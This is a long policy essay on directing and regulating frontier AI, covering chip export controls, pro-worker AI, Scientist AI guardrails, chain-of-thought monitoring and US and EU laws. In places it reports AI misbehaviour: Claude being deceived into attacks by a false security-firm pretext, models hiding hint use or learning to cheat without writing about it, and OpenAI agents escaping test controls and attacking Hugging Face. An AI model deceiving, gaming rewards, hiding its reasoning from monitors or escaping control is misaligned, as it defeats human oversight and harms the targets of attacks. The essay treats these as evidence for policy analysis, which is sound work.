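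AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, then stopped shipping without explaining why. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. These figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 H200s if each costs roughly $30,000. The Hong Kong figure may include chips that Nvidia did not record as licensed sales to China. Both reports still suggest that Chinese import policy, as well as American export policy, was limiting the supply of H200s by late 2026.

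Smuggling makes the totals even less certain. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that federal investigators were examining whether buyers had unlawfully rerouted chips.

### Did scarcity change what Chinese developers built?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers the best evidence that US export controls on chips changed what Chinese engineers worked on. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. The H800's weakness was its slow links to other chips, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard on that problem. They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication and limited how many servers the model could send each piece of text to. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that its main problem was the ban on advanced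 chips rather than money.

The match between the feature the rule restricted and the work that followed is hard to explain as coincidence, but it is weaker evidence that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient overall. Developers everywhere were cutting the cost of training, and companies with plenty of chips also gain from using them well. In January 2025 Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly what the existing trend predicted, though he supports export controls and runs a competitor. OpenAI said at the time that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would also save computing power.

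Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap in hardware is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work.

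The controls have therefore probably limited the amount of computing China has more than the quality of its best models. Scarcity may have encouraged efficiency, or followers may be able to copy leaders cheaply. Either would explain why China's models lag only a little while its hardware lags a lot, so the lags alone are not evidence for one over the other. Chinese developers also rent computing abroad, so two data centres do not account for everything they can use.

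The shift to domestic hardware is easier to see, but it is harder to tell how much of it the export controls caused. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before the controls, and would have supported Huawei anyway. But Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could rely on getting them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This shows real progress, but running a finished model is easier than training one, so it doesn't show that Huawei has caught up.

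The United States has also tried to keep Huawei's chips from spreading. In May 2025 it warned companies that using certain Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes. If the warning deters foreign buyers, Huawei will have less revenue to pay for improvements. The warning has little force inside China, where the government can guarantee buyers.

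### The argument that regulation loses the race

Many American politicians and companies argue that regulating AI at home would let China take the lead. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI told the US government a month later that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, partly on these grounds, though the Senate removed it.

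The best argument for this view is that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI starts to speed up its own development, because the leader would then pull further ahead each month. That could be true even if rules are useful. On this view, a country that fell behind would also lose influence over how others use AI, so its careful rules would protect nobody. The GDPR's effect on new apps also suggests that a badly defined rule can do a lot of harm.

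How much a rule reduces a country's lead depends on whether it delays each model's release by a fixed time or slows research permanently. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and Chinese developers keep their present pace. A safety review that delays each release by two months, while work on the next model continues, reduces the lead to five months permanently. A rule that makes all research 10% slower reduces the lead by 1.2 months every year, so it disappears in just under six years. A rule that stops the newest model from helping to build its successor can add a further delay with every generation. Those who make the race argument often treat these rules alike.

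Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing and asks whether deregulation would help one win. He calls deregulating for this purpose the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions he says it depends on: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that extra speed makes a country safer on balance.

Abiri points out that the gap between American and Chinese models on one measure fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If any advantage fades that quickly, a country that gives up lasting protection gets only a brief gain in return. The figure is a useful warning, but a leaderboard score does not measure how many months a rival needs to catch up, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests that the United States has kept some lead. Abiri's point is also of little use for judging a future in which a few months matter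 much more than they do now.

On the second point, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, attract investment and sometimes help companies develop products. This depends on the strong form of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that regulation can spur enough innovation to more than offset the cost of complying with it. The strong form is doubtful, but answering the race argument requires only rules that prevent more harm than they cost.

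Abiri's third objection is the most persuasive. Unregulated developers at home can also help a country's enemies, because criminals and foreign governments can steal, copy or use what these developers release. He expects this to matter first for hacking and disinformation, and later for biological weapons. In the longer run, he argues, countries that race to build AI more capable than people may deploy systems that nobody can control, in which case winning the race would not keep a country safe.

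But the speed of copying also limits what domestic regulation can do. If dangerous abilities spread within months, American rules cannot protect Americans from a foreign model that never had to follow them. Abiri concludes that countries need to stop competing in this way, which depends heavily on agreements that governments have not made. His argument refutes the claim that every month of speed is worth more than any safety rule, but it does not show that any particular rule is worth its drawbacks.

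### China's own rules

The race argument is weaker if the rival also regulates, as China does. Since March 2022, companies there have had to register influential recommendation algorithms with the government and let users turn recommendations off. Under rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the public must pass a security assessment, and the chatbot must uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard published in 2024, companies should test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list.

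This is a performance standard with a clear number, although its purpose is partly censorship. It penalises the easy solution of refusing everything, so Chinese companies have to develop better filters and finer control over what their models write, which could serve safety as well as political control.

China's government exempted research and products not offered to the public there from its rules on generative AI, so companies can train powerful models before most of the duties apply. It also softened a draft rule that would have made developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. In September 2025 it began requiring visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. A plan published in August 2025 steers development towards practical use and aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027.

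China's developers became the closest rivals to America's while subject to these rules. That is good evidence that regulation isn't always ruinous, though Chinese companies might have done better without the rules. China's record also gives little guidance on how much stricter limits on dangerous capabilities would hold developers back, because its binding rules have dealt mostly with content and public services.

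When the rules shape a model's training, their effects spread abroad with the model, as Bradford's account would predict. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and people outside China who downloaded its R1 model found that it avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. But these effects last only until someone has a reason to remove them. In early 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions about such subjects and published the retrained model.

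### What would settle the question

If Beijing allowed large imports of American chips and Chinese companies still trained their best models on Huawei's, the period of scarcity would have moved them to a new path. If they went back to Nvidia, the controls and import limits would have held them on a second-best path only temporarily. Similarly, if DeepSeek's engineers dropped their methods for coping with slow links once they had faster ones, scarcity would have produced a workaround. If developers with plentiful chips kept using those methods, the controls would have helped produce a generally useful invention.

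Researchers would have to test the race argument differently, by measuring the lag between American and Chinese models in months, with the same method, before and after a demanding American rule took effect. They would also need to estimate how much Chinese progress depends on American work. If the lag shrank by about as much as the rule had delayed American companies, that would support the argument. If the lag stayed the same because Chinese development had slowed too, the rule would have slowed AI development in both countries without a treaty.

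## Does advanced AI offer different directions to choose between?

A government that wants to direct a technology needs at least two versions of it to choose between. The versions must differ technically, so that building one doesn't automatically produce the other. Somebody must be able to tell them apart with a test, or nobody can write a rule that favours one of them. They must also be close enough in value that a tolerable tax, subsidy or limit can change which one makers build.

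The catalytic converter met all three conditions. It was a separate device, a laboratory could measure its effect, and it added a modest cost to a car that still did what its buyer wanted. People who hope to direct AI have proposed several comparable choices, and some meet these conditions much better than others.

### AI that assists workers

Acemoglu uses the term "so-so automation" for automation that eliminates workers' jobs without making anyone much richer. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) quotes his definition of such technologies as "good enough to be adopted" but barely raising productivity.

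Self-checkout kiosks are a common example. Suppose a supermarket pays its cashiers $2,000 a week and kiosks would do the same work for $1,900. If the store switches, the cashiers lose $2,000 a week in wages, and the store saves only $100 a week, which it can spend on lower prices, expansion or other staff. If the kiosks cost $400 a week instead, the store would save $1,600, which could pay for a lot of work elsewhere.

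New technology also creates jobs by giving people new things to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute the slower growth of employment over three decades to faster displacement of workers, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, therefore want more AI that makes human skills more valuable by extending what workers can do. They illustrate the idea with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics:

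- The Automator tells "any kid with a screwdriver" what to do, so airlines can stop paying for mechanics' skills.
- The Assistant helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also helps novices compete with veterans.
- Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a job that hardly anyone does yet.

Only tools like Liftoff, which create new tasks, count as unambiguously pro-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms buy too few of them. Workers who are hard to replace can bargain for a share of a firm's profits, so managers may automate their jobs even if total output falls. Leading AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation. Many AI researchers also see the field's highest goal as building a machine that outperforms people at everything.

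Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine remedies, including stricter antitrust enforcement, more say for workers and looser occupational licensing. Three others resemble policies that have changed technologies before.

The first is tax, because American tax law burdens hiring more heavily than software. Suppose a task takes $100 of labour or $110 of software, and taxes add 25% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of software. Labour then costs the firm $125 and software costs $115.50, so the firm buys the software, although the software uses $10 more of society's resources. With equal tax rates, the firm would hire the worker.

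Governments could also use procurement. Public insurance pays $2.1 trillion of America's $4.9 trillion annual health bill, so officials could favour tools that support nurses and doctors. A 2009 law on electronic health records is a precedent. It offered payments and imposed penalties, and within a decade the share of American hospitals using the records rose from about 10% to nearly all.

The last of the three is research funding. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Some of that money could go to studying how people and AI work together, which is a scientific problem because some combinations do worse than one of the two alone.

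### Telling assistance from replacement

Acemoglu and colleagues concede that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology". They compare an assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work orders with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and guess that the two differ little technically. The assistant's designers wanted to give workers more independence, whereas Amazon's app seems designed for control. An employer could also use the assistant to control workers.

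Usage data also suggest that the difference between assistance and delegation depends more on the product than on the model. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, took a single prompt. People delegated more in Claude Code even when both products ran the same model. A rule favouring assistance would therefore have to apply to products and workplaces, because a rule on training could do little to separate the two uses.

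The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, doubts that officials could apply such a rule well. Its essay *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* says that to identify a so-so technology, they would have to predict whether it would help workers or replace them, how much it would raise productivity, and how that would affect jobs at other firms. They would also have to guess what later inventions it might lead to, when even Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, was still looking for uses for it in 1964.

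The essay's main example is the telephone exchange. Between the world wars, AT&T's mechanical switches replaced human operators in the United States, where the job employed a great many women. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that many operators lost their jobs and were less likely to be working years later, and that those who found new jobs tended to earn less. But younger women found work in other sectors without a significant fall in wages. The switches also led to the digital ones in modern telecommunications. The essay concludes that the government was right not to block the mechanical switches but should have helped the operators.

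This is a good argument against banning a technology for seeming so-so, but a weaker one against the remedies Acemoglu and colleagues propose. Equal tax rates require no prediction about any particular tool. The essay accepts research grants on the grounds that nobody awarding them considers demand for labour. But a funding agency can assess how well people work with a tool without forecasting employment. The younger women also did well partly because other sectors were hiring. If AI automates many kinds of office work at once, the next generation may have fewer other jobs to turn to.

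The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, objects to the category of pro-worker AI. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count a tool as clearly pro-worker if it helps less skilled people do experts' work, because the experts then face more competition. Gans replies that education does the same thing, and nobody calls universal literacy bad for workers. He also complains that many of the nine policies have no clear connection to a market failure. That criticism is fair for building AI expertise in government but less so for the tax example.

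Acemoglu and colleagues' own account of a search tool for patent examiners supports Gans's doubts about prediction. They tentatively call the tool pro-worker if examiners use the time it saves to make deeper comparisons, but not if examiners merely do the same job faster, and nobody could learn which will happen by inspecting the software. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) also calls the distinction between automating and augmenting work vague. It says that in an Amazon warehouse, it is unclear whether the machines augment the workers or the workers augment the machines.

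### How strongly customers want automation

Demand for assistance is substantial. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 52% of conversations on its chat website as augmentation, in which a person learns, revises or gets feedback, and 45% as automation. Automation still dominated when businesses connected their own software directly to Anthropic's models. By June 2026, sessions of all kinds increasingly consisted of long tasks that the AI did by itself.

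Keeping a person involved costs little while AI makes mistakes that the person can catch. Acemoglu and colleagues rely heavily on this point. A doctor benefits from an imperfect stethoscope, but nobody would accept a robot surgeon that sometimes froze. They wrote in February 2026 that AI was not ready to automate most expert work, but that judgement is already dated, since AI now does much of the research and programming for building new AI. As models become more reliable, the person adds less but costs the same, so it takes a larger subsidy to keep the version that involves a person competitive with the one that doesn't.

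Drago expects people to pay for tools that keep them employable, but he thinks this market could disappear. Ordinary workers have buying power only while they have incomes, so if enough of them lose their jobs, tools that assist them could stop making commercial sense. This is an argument for governments to act early, though they would have to do so before knowing which tools help.

Changing what developers compete on may be a cheaper way to influence them. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that economic models treat the direction of AI as a response to prices or policy and seldom examine leaderboards and benchmarks, which also steer research. A public benchmark that scored a person and a model working together would give developers a reason to improve their joint performance.

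### Predictors and specialists instead of agents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as repairing a program or booking a trip. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that an agent can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, leads research at LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build Scientist AI, a highly intelligent system that would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely statements are to be true.

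Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work. Software first rewrites the training data so that "someone claimed X" is distinct from "X is true". A salesman's boast then becomes evidence about the salesman, rather than a fact to believe or a manner to copy. Next, training teaches a predictor Q to approximate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data D:

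Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here y is a statement, such as "this drug lowers blood pressure", and x is the context of the question. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, so flattering people would not increase its reward. An ordinary chatbot can learn to flatter because people reward answers they like.

Finally, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the harm that an answer might cause. It withholds the answer if

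log-odds(harm if it answers) − log-odds(harm if it stays silent) > α

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and α is a threshold that people set. If answering would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so a system with α set at 1 would withhold the answer. It would give an answer that raised the risk from 20% to 40%, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.98. The threshold therefore limits the relative increase in the odds of harm from each answer, but does not by itself cap the total risk.

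Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to understate danger consistently across many questions, and nothing in its training would push it to do so. For example, if 20 independent errors each had a 1 in 10 chance of occurring, the probability of all 20 occurring would be 10^−20. Real errors may share a cause, so the proof depends on assumptions about how rare such patterns of error are. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse, and no finished algorithm exists yet for rewriting the data.

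In *Keep the Future Human*, first posted in 2023 and heavily revised by 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre instead proposes prohibiting systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Companies could still build "tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties. A Go-playing program is capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but weak. Systems with two of the properties would be more useful and would need more care. Aguirre would enforce the prohibition with limits on computing power and strict liability for developers of systems that have all three.

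Both proposals permit much useful AI. Narrow systems already predict protein structures and play chess better than people, and sometimes better than general models. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre says people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there, though he admits that cures for diseases would take longer. *Superintelligent Agents* is more cautious about narrowness, because models learn each subject better when they are also trained on others. Narrow systems would therefore lose some capability even in their own fields.

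The market is moving toward more autonomous AI. Bengio and colleagues themselves argued in 2025 that competition between companies and countries favors it. The June 2026 figures on delegation no longer fit Aguirre's earlier description of most AI systems, in which people stayed closely involved and made the important decisions. LawZero has raised a little over $35 million in total, about 1% of what the US government spent on AI research in a single year, although Nvidia has also donated computing power.

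### Does a predictor stay safe once it has tools?

*Superintelligent Agents* explains how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out each answer and reports back the results. Bengio and colleagues say their proof does not rule out such uses. LawZero is itself now working on agentic extensions, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

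In LawZero's design, separate code handles searches and other tools, and auditors can read that code. Although the whole system acts, the predictor inside it remains different from an ordinary model. This helps against hidden goals, which training can otherwise bury among a model's billions of numbers, but it helps less against a bad goal written openly in the code. Auditors could easily read a short program that queried the predictor for the most profitable action and then took it, but they could not easily foresee what it would do next, so safety would depend on the guardrail.

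Aguirre's proposal has a similar difficulty. He would let companies combine limited components into a system that is both general and highly capable, provided people can follow what it does. A regulator who tested only the individual components could approve a combined system close to the kind Aguirre wants to prohibit. The regulator would have to test the complete system and check whether people made the important decisions or approved the system's choices without reviewing them.

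An inspector could apply a clearer test by checking training records to see whether developers ever rewarded a model for the effects of its outputs. Nearly all leading models would fail, because companies rely on reinforcement learning to make them useful. The test works, but applying it to every model would remove the products that customers now want most.

LawZero also proposes a less drastic use for Scientist AI, as a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' agents. Those companies could keep selling their agents with the guardrail added. *Superintelligent Agents* says that such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, which could be expensive. If checking each action took as much computation as choosing it, the running cost would double. The guardrail would also block some harmless actions.

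### Defence and attack in cyber security

Almost everyone favours AI that helps secure computers, and Drago sees no technical reason why attackers must get new tools first. But finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, to give defenders a head start. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, some decades old. Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Its hacking ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, which also made it better at fixing flaws. Customers pay for those improvements, so developers will keep making them.

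Testing a model cannot separate defence from attack if both use the same skill, so companies have to screen users instead. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, after telling the model that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. Stricter identity checks would stop some of these deceptions but would also shut out independent researchers who find many flaws and have no large employer to vouch for them.

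A head start is also useful only if defenders can act on it. When Anthropic announced the programme, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Three months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic's caution therefore gave defenders perhaps a few months before OpenAI's agents were attacking real targets.

Aguirre proposes a defensive technology that is easier to separate from offensive uses. He wants a national programme in which AI rewrites software so that people can prove mathematically that it is secure. A proof covers only the properties that someone has specified, but a program that provably cannot leak a password through a particular flaw remains safe from that flaw however good attackers become. The rewritten program is not a weapon, and a computer can check the proof. Someone would have to pay for the work,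 because many important programs are free and maintained by volunteers who have no budget for it.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer, which lets people look for signs of cheating or harmful plans. Engineers can also train a model to carry out these steps using lists of numbers that people cannot read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by more than 40 researchers, including several from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged developers to measure how well people can monitor written reasoning and to consider this when they train and release models. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists transparency into such reasoning among emerging safety measures but does not require it.

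Reasoning in words may limit what a model can do. If a model chooses from 100,000 word fragments, each fragment carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a list of 4,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits. The practical benefit of reasoning in numbers is less clear. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Meta trained a small model to reason this way. It solved 97% of a set of logic puzzles, compared with 78% for a version that reasoned in words. On a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 34%, compared with 43% for the version that used words. Leading developers still sold models that reasoned at least partly in words in 2026, so customers had not yet forced them to abandon words.

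Testing whether a model's written reasoning is complete is much harder than testing whether it writes any. In another Anthropic experiment in 2025, researchers slipped hints into questions, and one Claude model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the times it used one. The same year, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to cheat without writing about it. A regulator who rewarded harmless-looking reasoning could therefore get models that look safe without being safe, like diesel cars that are clean only in the laboratory. A rule against training on the written reasoning would avoid that incentive, and inspectors could check compliance in the developer's records.

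### Which choices resemble the catalytic converter

| Preferred version | Technically distinct? | What a test could examine | What makers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that assists workers | Mostly the same models in different products | Effects on jobs, after people have used it | Little while AI needs checking, more as it improves |
| Predictors and narrow systems in place of agents | Yes, until other software supplies the goals | Training records and the complete system | Independent work on long and varied tasks |
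| A guardrail on agents | Yes, as an added part | How many harmful and harmless actions it blocks | Computing power and some speed |
| Defensive cyber security | Not for finding flaws, but yes for provably secure software | Users' identities, or the proofs | Some customers, or the cost of rewriting software |
| Readable reasoning | Yes | Training records and experiments with hidden hints | Possible gains from reasoning in numbers |

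Readable reasoning comes closest to the catalytic converter. Companies already sell it, it leaves the product's uses unchanged, and they seem to give up little by using it so far. But it is harder to measure, because nobody can yet confirm that a model's written reasoning includes everything that influenced its answer, whereas an engineer can collect everything that leaves an exhaust pipe. Companies could also end up giving up much more if somebody found a much better way to reason in numbers. They would then have a strong reason to switch, so a requirement to keep reasoning readable would be easier to introduce before then.

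A guardrail is the next closest match, since it also adds a part to a product that people already buy. But by 1970 catalytic converters had been used in mines for years, whereas nobody has yet built a Scientist AI as capable as the agents it would have to monitor. Provably secure software also meets the conditions well, but it changes the systems AI might attack rather than the AI itself.

Replacing general agents with predictors or narrow tools would require developers to give up their product's main attraction. Customers increasingly pay for AI that finishes a long job by itself, and a system that only estimates probabilities does not do that unless somebody connects it to tools. Determinists expect control to fail in such cases, because no substitute works nearly as well. The policy still directs technology where a narrow system works just as well, as in predicting protein structures.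 Elsewhere it restrains one use of AI, and would need the same agreement between rival countries as a halt would.

AI that assists workers falls between these cases, and its position is changing as AI becomes more reliable. If a person still catches serious mistakes, equal taxes or a hospital's purchasing rules might be enough to shift the choice toward assistance. Once AI is reliable enough to work alone, a government would have to pay employers to keep people they no longer needed, and it would probably help those people more by paying them directly.

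## What have AI rules done to the direction of development so far?

As of December 2026, the rules governments have adopted on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) mostly require developers to follow a procedure or publish what they do. Hardly any set a result that a model must achieve, as the 1970 exhaust limits did for cars, so developers have little legal reason to prefer one kind of model to another.

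### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer operations. The developer of such a model must test it, partly by attacking it, then assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

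A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to study four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Each company also decides in advance how much risk it will accept, so two developers could have very different models and both comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused.

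A separate part of the Act sets duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, acknowledges that technical standards were late and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. When the American government delayed its exhaust limits, it applied weaker limits in the meantime, which kept converters on most cars, but the EU put no weaker version of the high-risk duties in place.

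The same law added a ban that comes closer to a performance standard. Since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Developers may still build models that can produce realistic images, but they may not sell a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the forbidden ones unless it has adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A better filter from one company could therefore raise the legal standard for the others. But the law gives no number for "sufficiently", so courts and regulators will have to decide how often a filter may fail.

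### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It is milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

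California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less takes less legal risk. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Public criticism may discourage vague promises, but the law sets no minimum level of safety.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. A developer could therefore lose control of its agents many times without having to report it. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm and cut the maximum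 fine from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions and duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. The act creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules and is funded by the large developers.

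| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | A process |
| EU, high-risk uses | Uses such as hiring | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | 3% or €15 million | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly a process |
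| EU, ban on abusive sexual images | Systems that foreseeably make them | Adequate safeguards before sale | 7% or €35 million | December 2026 | Nearly a result |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Disclosure, and keeping one's own promises |
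| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, with faster reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 | Same as California |

For a developer with $50 billion a year in revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to 1,500 maximum penalties under SB 53.

### Federal law and preemption

Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models by early December 2026. The main dispute was over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order could not itself cancel those laws.

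In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal plan so far for governing frontier AI, but judged that preemption made it harmful overall. The draft's duties resembled California's, but the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. The draft also provided for federally licensed independent auditors, though Bullock noted that it was unclear what a developer would have to do if an auditor found its safeguards inadequate.

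Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI, praised the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and go further by letting the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

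A single federal rule would spare AI developers from complying with many state laws. But California's power to set stricter exhaust limits kept catalytic converters in production while the federal government delayed its own limits. If Congress preempts state AI laws and sets only weak federal duties, no state could do the same for AI.

### What companies changed, and why

The most visible change is that leading developers now publish safety frameworks, but most did so before any law required it. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already did this voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became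 law. The laws therefore probably followed company practice more than they changed it.

The laws do make it harder for a company to abandon its framework quietly, and they cover developers that might never have written one. But complying can take little effort. Bullock reports that xAI satisfies SB 53 with a "barebones" document that describes its precautions in general terms. The law may have had little influence even on that document, since xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed SB 53.

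Companies have withheld or changed models for several reasons. Anthropic voluntarily kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a related model, Fable 5. In practice, Bullock explains, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The government clearly caused this change, but it used a power designed for other purposes and restrained one model without rewarding a safer design. By December the public could use a later version, Fable 5.2. The cause is less clear in an earlier European case. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU because the rules there were unpredictable, but its dispute with regulators was mainly about privacy law.

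OpenAI changed how it tests models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, in July 2026. The company reported in August that it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California announced an investigation in September and sued in November, so the lawsuit cannot have caused those changes, though fear of one might have contributed.

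According to California, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments and missed signs that agents had escaped. If the state wins, a court could order specific precautions. Dickinson could fairly cite the case as evidence that general law can be applied to a new technology, though only after an attack.

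Outside evaluation has also been mostly voluntary. Anthropic let METR examine its research in October 2026, although no law required it to. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties. Illinois has passed a law that will require independent audits. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to be the least troublesome, because AI companies will choose and pay them, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed audit rules.

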